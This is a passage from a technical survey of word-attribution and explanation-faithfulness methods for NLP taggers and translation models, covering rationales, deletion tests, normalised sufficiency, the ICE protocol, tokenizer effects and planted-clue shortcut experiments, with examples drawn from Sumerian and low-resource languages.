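The method needs only the model's probabilities, but an ordinary model handles sentences with missing words badly. When GPT-2, an English language model, was given only the word "the" from somewhere other than the start of a text, it predicted another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore trained each model further on texts with words left out. This did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, but the rationales explain the retrained model and may not fit the original.

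Two tests of the method used a German-English transformer. The first compared rationales with 500 hand-aligned sentences, using forced decoding. The second joined unrelated sentence pairs end to end. A word in the translation of one sentence should not depend on the other, so a rationale "crosses over" if it includes a word from the other sentence.

| Method | Source words per rationale | AER | First word chosen is aligned | Crosses over in the source | Crosses over in the output |
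|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned gradient (L2 norm) | 10.2 | 82% | 63% | 6% | 6% |
| Input times gradient | 13.2 | 90% | 40% | 42% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 85% | 42% | 23% | 14% |
| Attention, all layers | 10.7 | 82% | 66% | 8% | 12% |
| Greedy | 4.9 | 78% | 64% | 9% | 2% |

For the other methods, the researchers added words in order of their scores until the prediction was correct. The AER of 78%, which would be terrible for an alignment program, is largely due to length, since a rationale has almost five source words and an annotator usually links one or two. The greedy method also does better mostly because it stops sooner, since its first word was no more likely to be aligned than the first word from attention.

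The crossover test needs no annotators, so it is attractive for a language with few experts. But it assumes that the model keeps the two sentences apart. A poor model might not, and then even a faithful rationale would cross over. The greedy method was clearly best only for the output words.

For English text without translation, Vafa and colleagues collected human rationales with a game that other projects could copy. One person read a passage and ranked its words by how useful they were for guessing the last word. A second person saw the words one at a time, in that order, until they guessed it. The words they had seen became the human rationale, so each rationale was enough for at least one reader to guess the word. Token F1 over 107 passages was 0.35 for the greedy method and 0.28 for the next best. An Assyriologist's marks on a line of Sumerian have not been checked this way, but a second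 Assyriologist could do it.

### Clues in earlier sentences

The information needed to translate a word may be in another sentence. If one sentence mentions some sheep and the next begins "They are", a translator into French needs to know that *brebis* ("ewes") is feminine before writing *elles*. A word alignment would link *elles* to "They" and miss its dependence on *brebis*. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced PECoRe, a method for such cases, and a version is now part of Inseq.

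PECoRe first finds the output words that depend on the earlier sentences. It runs the model with and without them and compares the two sets of probabilities for each next word:

D = Σ_w P_with(w) × log[P_with(w) / P_without(w)]

The sum covers every word w in the vocabulary. A high D means the earlier sentences changed the prediction a lot. The second step attributes that change to particular words in the earlier sentences, for example by taking the gradient of D.

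The researchers tested this on 650 English-French examples in which people had marked both the words that depended on context and the clues to them. Before scoring, they checked whether the models needed the context. On a pronoun dataset, their largest bilingual model chose the right word in 83% of translations. In 58%, it was right only with context. In the other 25%, it would have been right without context, often because it defaults to masculine pronouns. A person would still mark a clue in those examples, but the model's attribution should not be expected to match it. For ambiguous words, the model was right 38% of the time, and right only with context 10% of the time.

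The probability comparison was fairly good at finding the words that people had marked as depending on context, but the share of total attribution that fell on the earlier sentences was a poor guide. In the second step, agreement with the human clues fell when PECoRe had to find the dependent words itself instead of starting from the human marks. The drop was largest on the pronoun data, which most resembled the models' training examples. Tests that tell the software which word to explain may therefore overstate how closely a model agrees with people.

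PECoRe also found errors that no annotator would have thought to mark. In one sports report, a model translated the score "26-00" as "26:00", apparently because the previous sentence gave a time as "10:00". In another text, it used the feminine *elles* for a king and a woman travelling together, which PECoRe traced to a "mob of market women" in the previous sentence. Both mistakes would look correct in an alignment, since each wrong word is linked to the right source word. Models could easily make similar errors when translating administrative tablets, because the tablets repeat number formats and formulas.

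### Marks on errors

People can also mark the errors in a translation. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition for systems that rate a translation without comparing it to a human translation and identify the words that lower its quality. Six systems took part. Systems for this kind of task often apply an attribution method to the output of a model that scores whole sentences.

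If the highlighted words match the human error marks, the scoring model is probably responding to the same problems the annotator found. But the attribution explains the scoring model, which is usually separate from the translation model. It can show that "255" lowered the score without showing why the translation model produced it.

Two kinds of error are more informative about the translation model itself: hallucinations, which are content unrelated to the source, and omissions, which leave out part of the source. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) provides human marks for both, at the sentence and word levels, in 18 translation directions. *OTTAWA* (2024) lists the language pairs as English with Arabic, Russian, Spanish, German, Mandarin, Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yorùbá, plus Spanish with Yorùbá. Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yorùbá are low-resource. The dataset has 2,865 examples, with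 145 to 197 per direction, and each is rated as having no, small, partial or full hallucination or omission.

Internal detection methods use the translation model's own calculations, such as the probability it gave its output, while external methods use another model to compare the source text with its translation. Dale and colleagues found that conclusions drawn from a single language pair largely failed to hold across all 18 translation directions. A method that works well for German may therefore need to be tested again for Yorùbá.

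These marks could also help to test attributions. If an annotator has marked an output word as unrelated to the source, the source words should get low scores and the earlier output higher ones. One exception could be "basketoftablets", which an annotator might well call a hallucination because it has nothing to do with barley rations. The Sumerian highlights suggest that the model got it from *sze-ba*, the word for those rations. The attribution could therefore be right about the cause even though the annotator would be right that the meanings are unrelated.

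*OTTAWA* detects hallucinations and omissions with a word aligner. An output word that aligns with no source word may be a hallucination, and a source word that aligns with no output word may be an omission. For Sumerian, this approach would have to allow for words such as "of".

### Highlights that compare two texts

Most attribution methods score each word separately, but an error in translation is a mismatch between two phrases. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, therefore highlight phrases in pairs. They explain a model that rates how closely an English sentence matches the meaning of a sentence in another language. Their method aligns the words, extracts pairs of matching or nearly matching phrases, and deletes one pair at a time. If the rating rises, the deleted pair probably contained a difference in meaning. In one example, the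 English text has "national anthem" where the French has *chant patriotique* ("patriotic song").

Because long deletions remove more differences, the method also favours short phrases. For a deletion that leaves the two texts with a non-negative rating, it multiplies the new rating by

exp(−|p| / |S|)

where |p| is the length of the deleted pair and |S| is the total length of both sentences. It then repeats the process until the rating indicates a match or no deletion helps.

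Briakou and colleagues compared the highlights with human ones for 418 English-French sentence pairs with small differences in meaning. The table gives the results for the English side. The last column gives the estimated F1 of random highlights covering the same share of the words, given that people marked 39% of them.

| Method | Share of words highlighted | F1 | Estimated F1 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
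| Random | 50% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 30% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| SHAP | 25% | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Phrase pairs | 37% | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Briakou and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP did worse than random highlights. This is partly because the random highlights covered half the text. Both methods did somewhat better than random highlights of the same length, but still far worse than the phrase pairs.

The researchers say these scores can be misleading, so they tested whether the highlights helped bilingual speakers find differences in meaning between sentences. Twelve people took part for English-French and 12 for English-Spanish, and they made half their judgements with highlights and half without. Highlights raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.83 for French and from 0.67 to 0.80 for Spanish. Agreement between participants also improved, with kappa rising from 0.51 to 0.66 for French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for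 Spanish. The samples were small, and the researchers used a lenient significance level of 0.1.

In a second study, 40 people checked English translations of Portuguese for serious errors. Some errors reversed a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, such as "benefits" to "harms". Participants found 54% of these reversals without highlights and 72% with them. For other serious errors, such as invented phrases, the rise from 52% to 58% was not statistically significant. Some participants complained of false alarms or worried about overlooking errors in the unmarked text.

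The highlights were evidently useful, which is a more practical result than an agreement score. But any program that pointed to the right phrases would have helped, even if it didn't describe how the rating model worked. Neither study gave participants LIME or SHAP highlights, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from pairing the phrases. Briakou and colleagues tested only high-resource languages and warn that automatic alignments are likely to be worse for other languages. A wrong alignment would pair the wrong phrases, which could mislead a reader more than a stray highlight on one word.

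### Xhosa, Tswana and Zulu

*Assessing interpretability in machine translation models for low-resource languages* (Gomba, 2024), a master's dissertation from the University of Pretoria, applied attention analysis to low-resource African languages. It compared two transformers that translated Xhosa and Tswana into Zulu. One was a small model trained from scratch with the OpenNMT software. The other was M2M100, a multilingual model with 418 million parameters, which Gomba trained further on the same data. The data contained about 1.06 million sentence pairs for Xhosa-Zulu and 337,000 for Tswana-Zulu.

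The small model had higher BLEU scores than M2M100, 29.59 against 28.25 when translating from Xhosa and 22.19 against 18.93 from Tswana. Native speakers judged translations of four sentences per language pair from a different collection and rejected everything the small model produced. With all the training data, M2M100 correctly translated all four Xhosa sentences and two of the four Tswana ones. Eight sentences are too few to rank the models precisely, but the small model's failures were extreme. One version, trained on two-thirds of the data, translated two unrelated Xhosa sentences as "Francene Turomsha". Some of its other outputs look like fragments of travel websites, so the BLEU test, which used text from the same source as the training data, may have rewarded the wrong skills.

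Gomba plotted attention weights for one sentence per language pair and training set. For one of the two meaningless "Francene Turomsha" translations, the weights were partly diagonal, a pattern Gomba associates with direct correspondence between words. M2M100's weights were spread fairly evenly over the sentence, even when the translation was correct. A comparison with word alignments would therefore seem to rate the explanation of the meaningless translation above that of a correct one.

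Three researchers with experience of machine translation or software rated how satisfying the explanations were. For the small model, they gave the analysis of attention patterns 5 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and for trust. These ratings measure plausibility, and they were high even though all of the model's translations were wrong. The native speakers judged only the translations, and nobody marked which source words the output was based on.

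For "Francene Turomsha", a native speaker would presumably have marked no source words. Attention weights could never match that, because they always add up to 1 across the source sentence, even when the output has little to do with it. An attribution that also scores the earlier output words, or measures how far the output's probability falls when the source is removed, could at least show that the model had made little use of the source sentence.

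## Deletion tests of faithfulness

A deletion test compares a toolkit's attributions with the model's behaviour, whereas an agreement score compares them with a person's marks. The software removes the highlighted words, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, so the test doesn't need an expert.

The tagger with the full-stop rule shows the difference. In "Sidney Bell sold the barley in Florence.", one toolkit highlighted the full stop and the other highlighted "in". The table gives invented probabilities for the place label, and "Florence" is never deleted.

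| Highlighted | Full sentence | Highlight removed | Only the highlight and "Florence" kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| . | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

An expert would prefer the second toolkit, but the deletion test correctly favours the first.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of English benchmarks for explanations, defined the two standard measures. If F is the probability of the label the model originally chose, x the full text and r the highlighted words, then

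comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without r)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(r alone)

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should weaken the prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should preserve it. The full stop scores 0.70 on comprehensiveness and 0.05 on sufficiency, and "in" scores 0.02 and 0.65. Either measure can be negative if the model becomes more confident with fewer words.

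The two measures can disagree. The toy tagger from earlier calls a word a place if the sentence contains "in" or "city". If a sentence contains both clues and a toolkit highlights only "in", sufficiency is a perfect 0, but comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result, because "city" remains after "in" is deleted. Highlighting both clues gives a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1. Highlighting the whole sentence gives the same scores, so a fair comparison requires every method to highlight the same number of words.

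Papers also differ on which direction is good. Zaman and Belinkov count low sufficiency as good, as does *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025). But high scores are good in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) and in the work of Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. Their version subtracts the drop from 1 and rescales the result using the model's output for an empty input. Unless the model is more confident with fewer words, the formula simplifies to

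normalised sufficiency = [F(r alone) − F(empty)] / [F(x) − F(empty)]

If the tagger gives the place label a probability of 0.10 for empty context, the normalised score is 0.94 for the full stop and 0.19 for "in". The same good highlight scores 0.05 under the original formula and 0.94 under the normalised one, so readers need to check which formula each paper uses before comparing results.

Deletion is only one way to measure faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from the reference input, and any method with the completeness property passes this check automatically.

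### How many words to delete

As with agreement scores, somebody has to decide how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to take as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. In essence, with K deletion sizes,

average comprehensiveness = (1/K) × Σₖ [F(x) − F(x without rₖ)]

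where rₖ is the set of top-ranked tokens at size k. Sufficiency works the same way. The average is often called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

For comparison, DeYoung and colleagues also ranked the tokens at random. The table shows their averages for a BERT-based classifier on film reviews and on sentence pairs, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

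| Ranking | Reviews, comprehensiveness | Reviews, sufficiency | Pairs, comprehensiveness | Pairs, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the sentence pairs, attention was worse than random on sufficiency and barely better on comprehensiveness. LIME did best overall, but it gets its scores by deleting words, so a deletion test suits it.

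The test also becomes less informative when the model is weak, as is common in low-resource languages. On articles about medical trials, where the classifier's F1 was only 0.429, comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for a random ranking. DeYoung and colleagues found that weak models generally showed only marginal differences of this kind.

### The objection to damaged sentences

Removing half the words from the Florence sentence might leave "Bell the in Florence". The tagger's training data contained nothing like this, so the probability could fall because the text is strange and not because it has lost evidence. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) reports that deleting irrelevant words sometimes caused a large drop because it broke the grammar. For that reason, its deletion test removes only whole sentences from longer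 texts.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. They point out that for a particular trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the drop. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to damaged text can depend instead on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

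Their example is a classifier that labels the sentiment of single words. To test a word, the software replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder that BERT-like models use in their first round of training. Every test then compares a word with the same masked input, so the score depends on the classifier's output for an input that its sentiment training never included. Most of the Sumerian phrases have only one word, so they have the same problem.

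*Robust Infidelity* (2023) argues that deletion scores depend on behaviour that is hard to predict and may vary greatly between models. In experiments reported in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), a standard deletion measure sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

The accuracy a classifier loses when words are deleted depends partly on how the software removes them. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of words at random and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. Replacing words with all-zero embeddings, a common default, lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10 percentage points more than using the mask token did.

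### Partial deletion, replacement words and retraining

Zhao and Aletras proposed removing only part of each word. Their soft versions of the two measures randomly set some of the numbers in a token's embedding to zero, depending on its attribution score aᵢ:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and otherwise 0

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For sufficiency, q is aᵢ, so a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers. For comprehensiveness, q is 1 − aᵢ, so the same token keeps about 20%. This method uses all the scores and avoids choosing how many words to delete. But the scores must first be converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and how this is done affects the result.

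Zhao and Aletras counted how often each measure rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time and the ordinary version 39.4%. For sufficiency, the soft version did so 46.2% of the time and the ordinary version 34.9%. The soft measures did better, but choosing between the real and random scores by coin toss would give 50%. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, because the formulas turn every negative drop into zero. Many of the real attributions may also have been no better than random. Ruling that out would require a known answer, such as planted clues provide. Soft measures have still spread to language models that generate text, for example in *ReAGent* (2024) and *Noiser* (2025).

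Another option is to replace the words with others, which keeps the sentence at its normal length. But replacements also add new evidence. If "for" replaces "in" before "Florence", the tagger loses a clue to a place and may gain a clue to a person. This may be why one form of replacement did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison. When they averaged the classifier's predictions over words that a language model suggested for the gaps, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best removal method.

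The most direct remedy is to train the model on sentences with words missing, as Vafa and colleagues did before looking for the smallest set of words that was enough for the model's prediction. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with random words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average on complete texts and rose by up to 22.9 points on incomplete ones. On sentence pairs, average comprehensiveness fell from 0.82 to 0.75 for LIME and rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for integrated gradients. Some of the original gap between the two methods therefore came from how an ordinary model reacts to unfamiliar input.

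Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, added a check that the remedy had worked. They trained RoBERTa on data in which half of the examples had anywhere from none to all of their words masked. They then used a statistical test to check whether masked test sentences produced unusual activations in the model. Finally, they masked the top-ranked words in steps, recalculated the attributions after each step, and compared the model's performance with its performance after random masking. Attribution methods that mask words generally did better than gradient methods.

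Zheng and colleagues also fine-tune on randomly masked text, and their test never removes a larger share of the input than the fine-tuning masked. They avoid an older approach that retrains the model on texts with each method's top-ranked words removed. The pattern of gaps can reveal the label, so the retrained model may do well by relying on the gaps instead of the remaining words.

As with Vafa and colleagues' method, explanations of the fine-tuned model may not apply to the original. This matters less to a team that trains its own tagger for a low-resource language, because it can train on masked sentences from the start and use the resulting tagger.

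### The ICE protocol

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model as it is. They remove words in two ways and compare the highlighted words with random sets of the same size each time. One of their examples is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a probability of 0.78. The probability for an empty input is 0.50. The attribution method highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the test keeps only those two words:

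retained signal = (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

This is normalised sufficiency without the upper limit of 1. The software then repeats the calculation with 50 random pairs of words. The highlighted pair beats 46 of them, a win rate of 92%.

Next, the software fills the gaps with words from other texts, excluding words that hint at a label.

| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the highlighted words kept | 0.72 | 0.61 |
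| Retained signal | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate against 50 random sets | 92% | 68% |

Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near-random and anything lower worse than random. By these limits 68% is still faithful, although their own table calls it only weakly so. They also calculate how likely a result this good would be by luck:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

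This gives 5/51, or 0.10, for deletion and 17/51, or 0.33, for replacement. Neither score is strong evidence because each comes from a single sentence, so the averages over about 500 texts matter more.

The main experiment tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, giving 56 settings. In 18 of them, the highlighted words did worse than random ones under deletion, and 14 of those 18 used gradient scores. Some win rates against random words, such as 49.6%, are indistinguishable from chance, but GPT-2's gradient scores won only 29.5% of the time on sentence pairs. In a few reviews that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the gradient scores highlighted "a" but not the adjectives.

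The choice between deletion and replacement could also reverse the verdict, as these win rates for attention show.

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, single review sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |

The largest gap between the two versions is 44 points. In 5 of the 28 attention settings, switching versions moved the win rate across the 55% threshold. Deletion usually gave higher figures on short texts and lower ones on long reviews, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves text that hardly resembles a review. Neither version is the correct one. The evidence for Qwen on sentence pairs is stronger than the evidence for Llama because both tests support it.

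Mask tokens, which worked well for BERT, are a bad choice here. In a small test with GPT-2, the win rate for attention was 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with masks. Basu and Chakraborty say that masking makes models of this type produce degenerate output.

They also tested French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, where win rates for attention ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%. Both extremes were in German, the lowest from DeepSeek with replacement and the highest from Qwen with deletion, so the range reflects differences between models and tests more than differences between languages. The datasets also differ between languages. When the researchers translated the same English sentences into French and German, GPT-2's rate rose from 15.8% to 37.6% in French and fell from 52.4% to 34.1% in German, which put French ahead. The French figure is doubtful, because another table in the paper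 gives 49.0% for what appears to be the same setting.

### Multilingual models and their tokenizers

For many languages, a team can choose between a multilingual model and one trained on that language alone. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) tests whether this choice affects faithfulness. It compares two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, with single-language versions of BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks in each of five languages. The models in each pair were about equally accurate. The table gives normalised sufficiency divided by the score for random attributions, averaged over five attribution methods. Higher is better, and 1 is no better than random.

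| Language | BERT | mBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Chinese | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Spanish | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| French | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| Hindi | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The multilingual model did better in every language in the BERT pair but was never clearly better in the RoBERTa pair. The gap was widest for comprehensiveness in French, where RoBERTa scored 1.51 and XLM-R scored 1.06.

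Zhao and Aletras suggest model size as one reason. With a larger version of XLM-R, the average sufficiency gap widened from 0.10 to 0.19. But mBERT is also larger than the single-language BERT models and scored higher than they did, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Their other explanation is the tokenizer. XLM-R's tokenizer splits 26.1% of English words into pieces, compared with 7.6% for RoBERTa's. Across English, Spanish and French, a larger difference in splitting correlated with lower faithfulness in the multilingual model (−0.79 to −0.91). But these correlations rest on only six points, three from each pair of models, and mostly reflect the difference between the BERT and RoBERTa pairs. Within each pair, the pattern is weak or absent.

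In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers gave XLM-R the French model's tokenizer, adapted its embeddings to match, and trained it on the same French tasks. The table shows comprehensiveness relative to random, averaged over the five methods.

| Model | Tokenizer | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.51 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted to French | French | 1.35 |
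| XLM-R, adapted to French | French | 1.37 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual | 1.06 |

The new tokenizer closed about 70% of the gap, but it may have changed the test more than the explanations. If the software deletes "bar" and leaves "ley", the model may still recognise "barley", and comprehensiveness will be low even though the attribution found the right word. The soft measures support this interpretation, because they showed no significant gap between multilingual and single-language models. Deleting whole words would be a simple check.

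Basu and Chakraborty conclude that tokenization does not predict faithfulness. GPT-2 used 8.1 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and its attention scores had a win rate of 65.4%. It used only 1.8 times as many for French, where the win rate was 15.8%. Their conclusion is compatible with Zhao and Aletras's finding, because Zhao and Aletras changed the tokenizer while keeping the language and tasks the same, whereas ICE compared languages with different datasets. The ICE comparison also relies on the doubtful French figure. The choice of tokenizer can therefore affect faithfulness within a language even if tokenization does not reliably predict which languages will have faithful attributions. Neither study includes a language with as little data as Wolof or Sumerian.

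### Phrases of one to five words

Averaging over deletion sizes hardly works on very short texts. In a five-word phrase, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% all mean deleting one word if the software rounds up, and 50% means deleting three. Four of the five scores in the average then come from deleting the same top-ranked word. If the software rounds down, the three smallest sizes delete nothing.

Win rates are also lower for short phrases because a random set of words is often identical to the highlighted set, and ICE counts a tie as a failure to win. The table shows the expected win rates under deletion when the test keeps one word and no two words score the same.

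| Words in the phrase | Win rate for the best word | Win rate for a randomly chosen word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% |

A perfect attribution for a two-word phrase would count as near-random, and a random attribution for a five-word phrase would count as worse than random. The film-review example has the same problem. Its five words form ten possible pairs, so even the best pair should win only about 90% of the time.

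Short phrases also let a team test every possible set of words instead of sampling, as Hase and colleagues did for texts of up to about ten tokens. A five-word phrase has only 32 sets, so the team can see exactly where the highlighted words rank. On longer texts, they found that trying random sets and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, for the same amount of computation. A highlight can therefore beat the average random set and still be far from the best one.

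A single five-word phrase is weak evidence, because a randomly chosen word has a one-in-five chance of being the one whose removal matters most, so results need to be pooled across phrases. If the top-scored word were also the one whose removal mattered most in 35 of 100 such phrases, that would be well above the 20 expected by chance. Occlusion would pass this test every time because it is the same calculation, so the test is useful only for other methods.

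Word-level tests should leave out one-word phrases, because deleting a phrase's only word shows only what the model does with no input. For Sumerian, a team could instead test the signs within a word, such as the {ki} in *ur-bi2-lum{ki}*.

### Adapting the tests to taggers

No published study appears to have run these tests on a tagger, but the formulas need only small changes. For the label yₜ that the tagger chose for word t,

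comprehensivenessₜ = P(yₜ | x) − P(yₜ | x without r)

sufficiencyₜ = P(yₜ | x) − P(yₜ | word t and r alone)

The word being labeled has to stay, because without it there is nothing to label. Similarly, Hase and colleagues never removed words from the question in tasks that combine a question with a document. The random sets should also come only from the context.

For a name of several words, F should be the probability of the whole sequence of labels, since the label on "Bell" depends partly on the one on "Sidney". With BERT-like taggers, masking the context words is better than deleting them because it keeps every word in its original position. When the tagger is wrong, the test should measure the probability of the label the tagger chose.

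### Adapting the tests to translation models

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, ran a deletion test on translation models. They used integrated gradients to score each source word's contribution to the whole translation, then removed up to five of the top-scored words and measured how much BLEU fell. They tried deleting the words, setting their embeddings to zero, and replacing them with other words of the same part of speech.

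Deletion harmed Chinese-English translation most and replacement least, but integrated gradients performed best with all three perturbations. Removing the five words it ranked highest left BLEU more than 4 points lower than removing five random words. It also beat attention weights by about 1 point. This is more reassuring than the reversals in ICE, though He and colleagues had between 1.9 million and 35.5 million sentence pairs per language pair. They also compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which scores each source word by how much BLEU changes without it. Occlusion was better at finding the single most important word but worse when the test removed two or more, probably because the effects of separate words don't add up.

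A drop in BLEU shows that some source words mattered to the translation, but not which output word each one affected. It is also a crude measure for a five-word line. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe an alternative that measures the fall in the log-probability of one output word:

dropⱼ = log P(yⱼ | earlier output, x) − log P(yⱼ | earlier output, x without r)

This gives a separate result for each output word, which a team can compare with a human word alignment. The earlier output should stay fixed during the test. If the model translates the altered source from scratch, its first few words may change, and that may change every later word.

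However, the fixed output can hide the effect of a deletion, because the model may predict a word such as the "of" in "under seal of" from the earlier output alone. A team can check for this by removing the whole source. If the probability of "of" hardly falls, no source word should get a high score for it, even if the expert marked one.

The Sumerian model that wrote "Monthy" for *sze-ba* would be a good case for both deletion and replacement. If the probability of "Monthy" fell sharply without *sze-ba*, the highlight would have identified the right source. Replacing *sze-ba* with another commodity word would then show whether the model was responding to *sze-ba* itself or to any commodity at the start of a line. In a language with many case endings, the replacement would need the same ending as the original, or the test would change the grammar as well as the meaning.

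## Tests with planted clues and with student models

Deletion tests have no known correct answer to compare attributions against. If deleting a toolkit's top-ranked words changes the model's prediction no more than deleting random ones, the attribution may be bad, or the damaged sentence may have confused the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to rely on a word they have chosen and then checking whether the toolkit finds it. They can also give one model's explanations to a second model and measure whether the explanations help it imitate the first.

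### Planting a clue

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted meaningless tokens in English film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, #0 stands for one label and #1 for the other. The researchers copied random training texts, inserted one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and gave the copy the label its token stood for. "Dreadful film, badly acted." might become "Dreadful film, #1 badly acted." with the label "positive". The copies made the training set 20% larger.

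In two harder versions, the clue is a pair of tokens. In one, #0 or #1 counts only if another special token is also in the text. In the other, every copy contains both #0 and #1, and the label depends on which comes first. These clues resemble ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself. The researchers also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so the model had to learn the combination.

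The team checked that the models relied on the clues by testing them on texts that each contained one. Models trained with the clues labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. On ordinary reviews and comments, training with clues lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

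The right explanation is then known, and precision measures how often a method finds it:

precision = average over test texts of |top k tokens ∩ clue tokens| / k

Here k is the number of tokens in the clue. The table gives precision for single-sentence reviews, which average 20 tokens. The "context" clue needs another special token, and the "order" clue depends on which token comes first.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | Recurrent, single | Recurrent, context | Recurrent, order |
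|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Saliency, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word reference | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
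| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Saliency with the L2 norm found the clues in BERT almost every time, but using the mean instead cut its precision to less than half. Bastings and colleagues say settings like this explain why another team found planted tokens only 12–13% of the time. The best method also depends on the network. Input times gradient did poorly on BERT but found all the single-token clues in the recurrent network.

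With an all-zero reference, integrated gradients did no better on BERT than input times gradient, and increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. One likely reason is that BERT rescales each token's embedding before its first layer. Shrinking an embedding therefore hardly changes the output until the embedding is close to zero, so most of the path is uninformative. Using the mask token as the reference raised precision on the single-token clue from 0.29 to 0.71. The Sumerian team, which also explained transformer predictions, varied the number of steps, but the reference input may have mattered more.

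These results come from one training run per model, on English texts with two possible labels. They are more useful for deciding which settings to avoid than for choosing the best method for a tagger.

### From nonsense tokens to ordinary words

A planted token is an unusually easy target. It has no other meaning and always indicates the correct label, and about one training text in six contains a clue. Ordinary clues, by contrast, overlap and sometimes indicate the wrong label.

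In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) came closer to ordinary language by using actors' names as clues. They edited film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment. Only 0.3% of the training reviews (about 72) contained the names, but accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original one. With names in 1% of the reviews, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. Even when a name matched its usual label only 80% of the time, misleading names lowered accuracy by 4 points.

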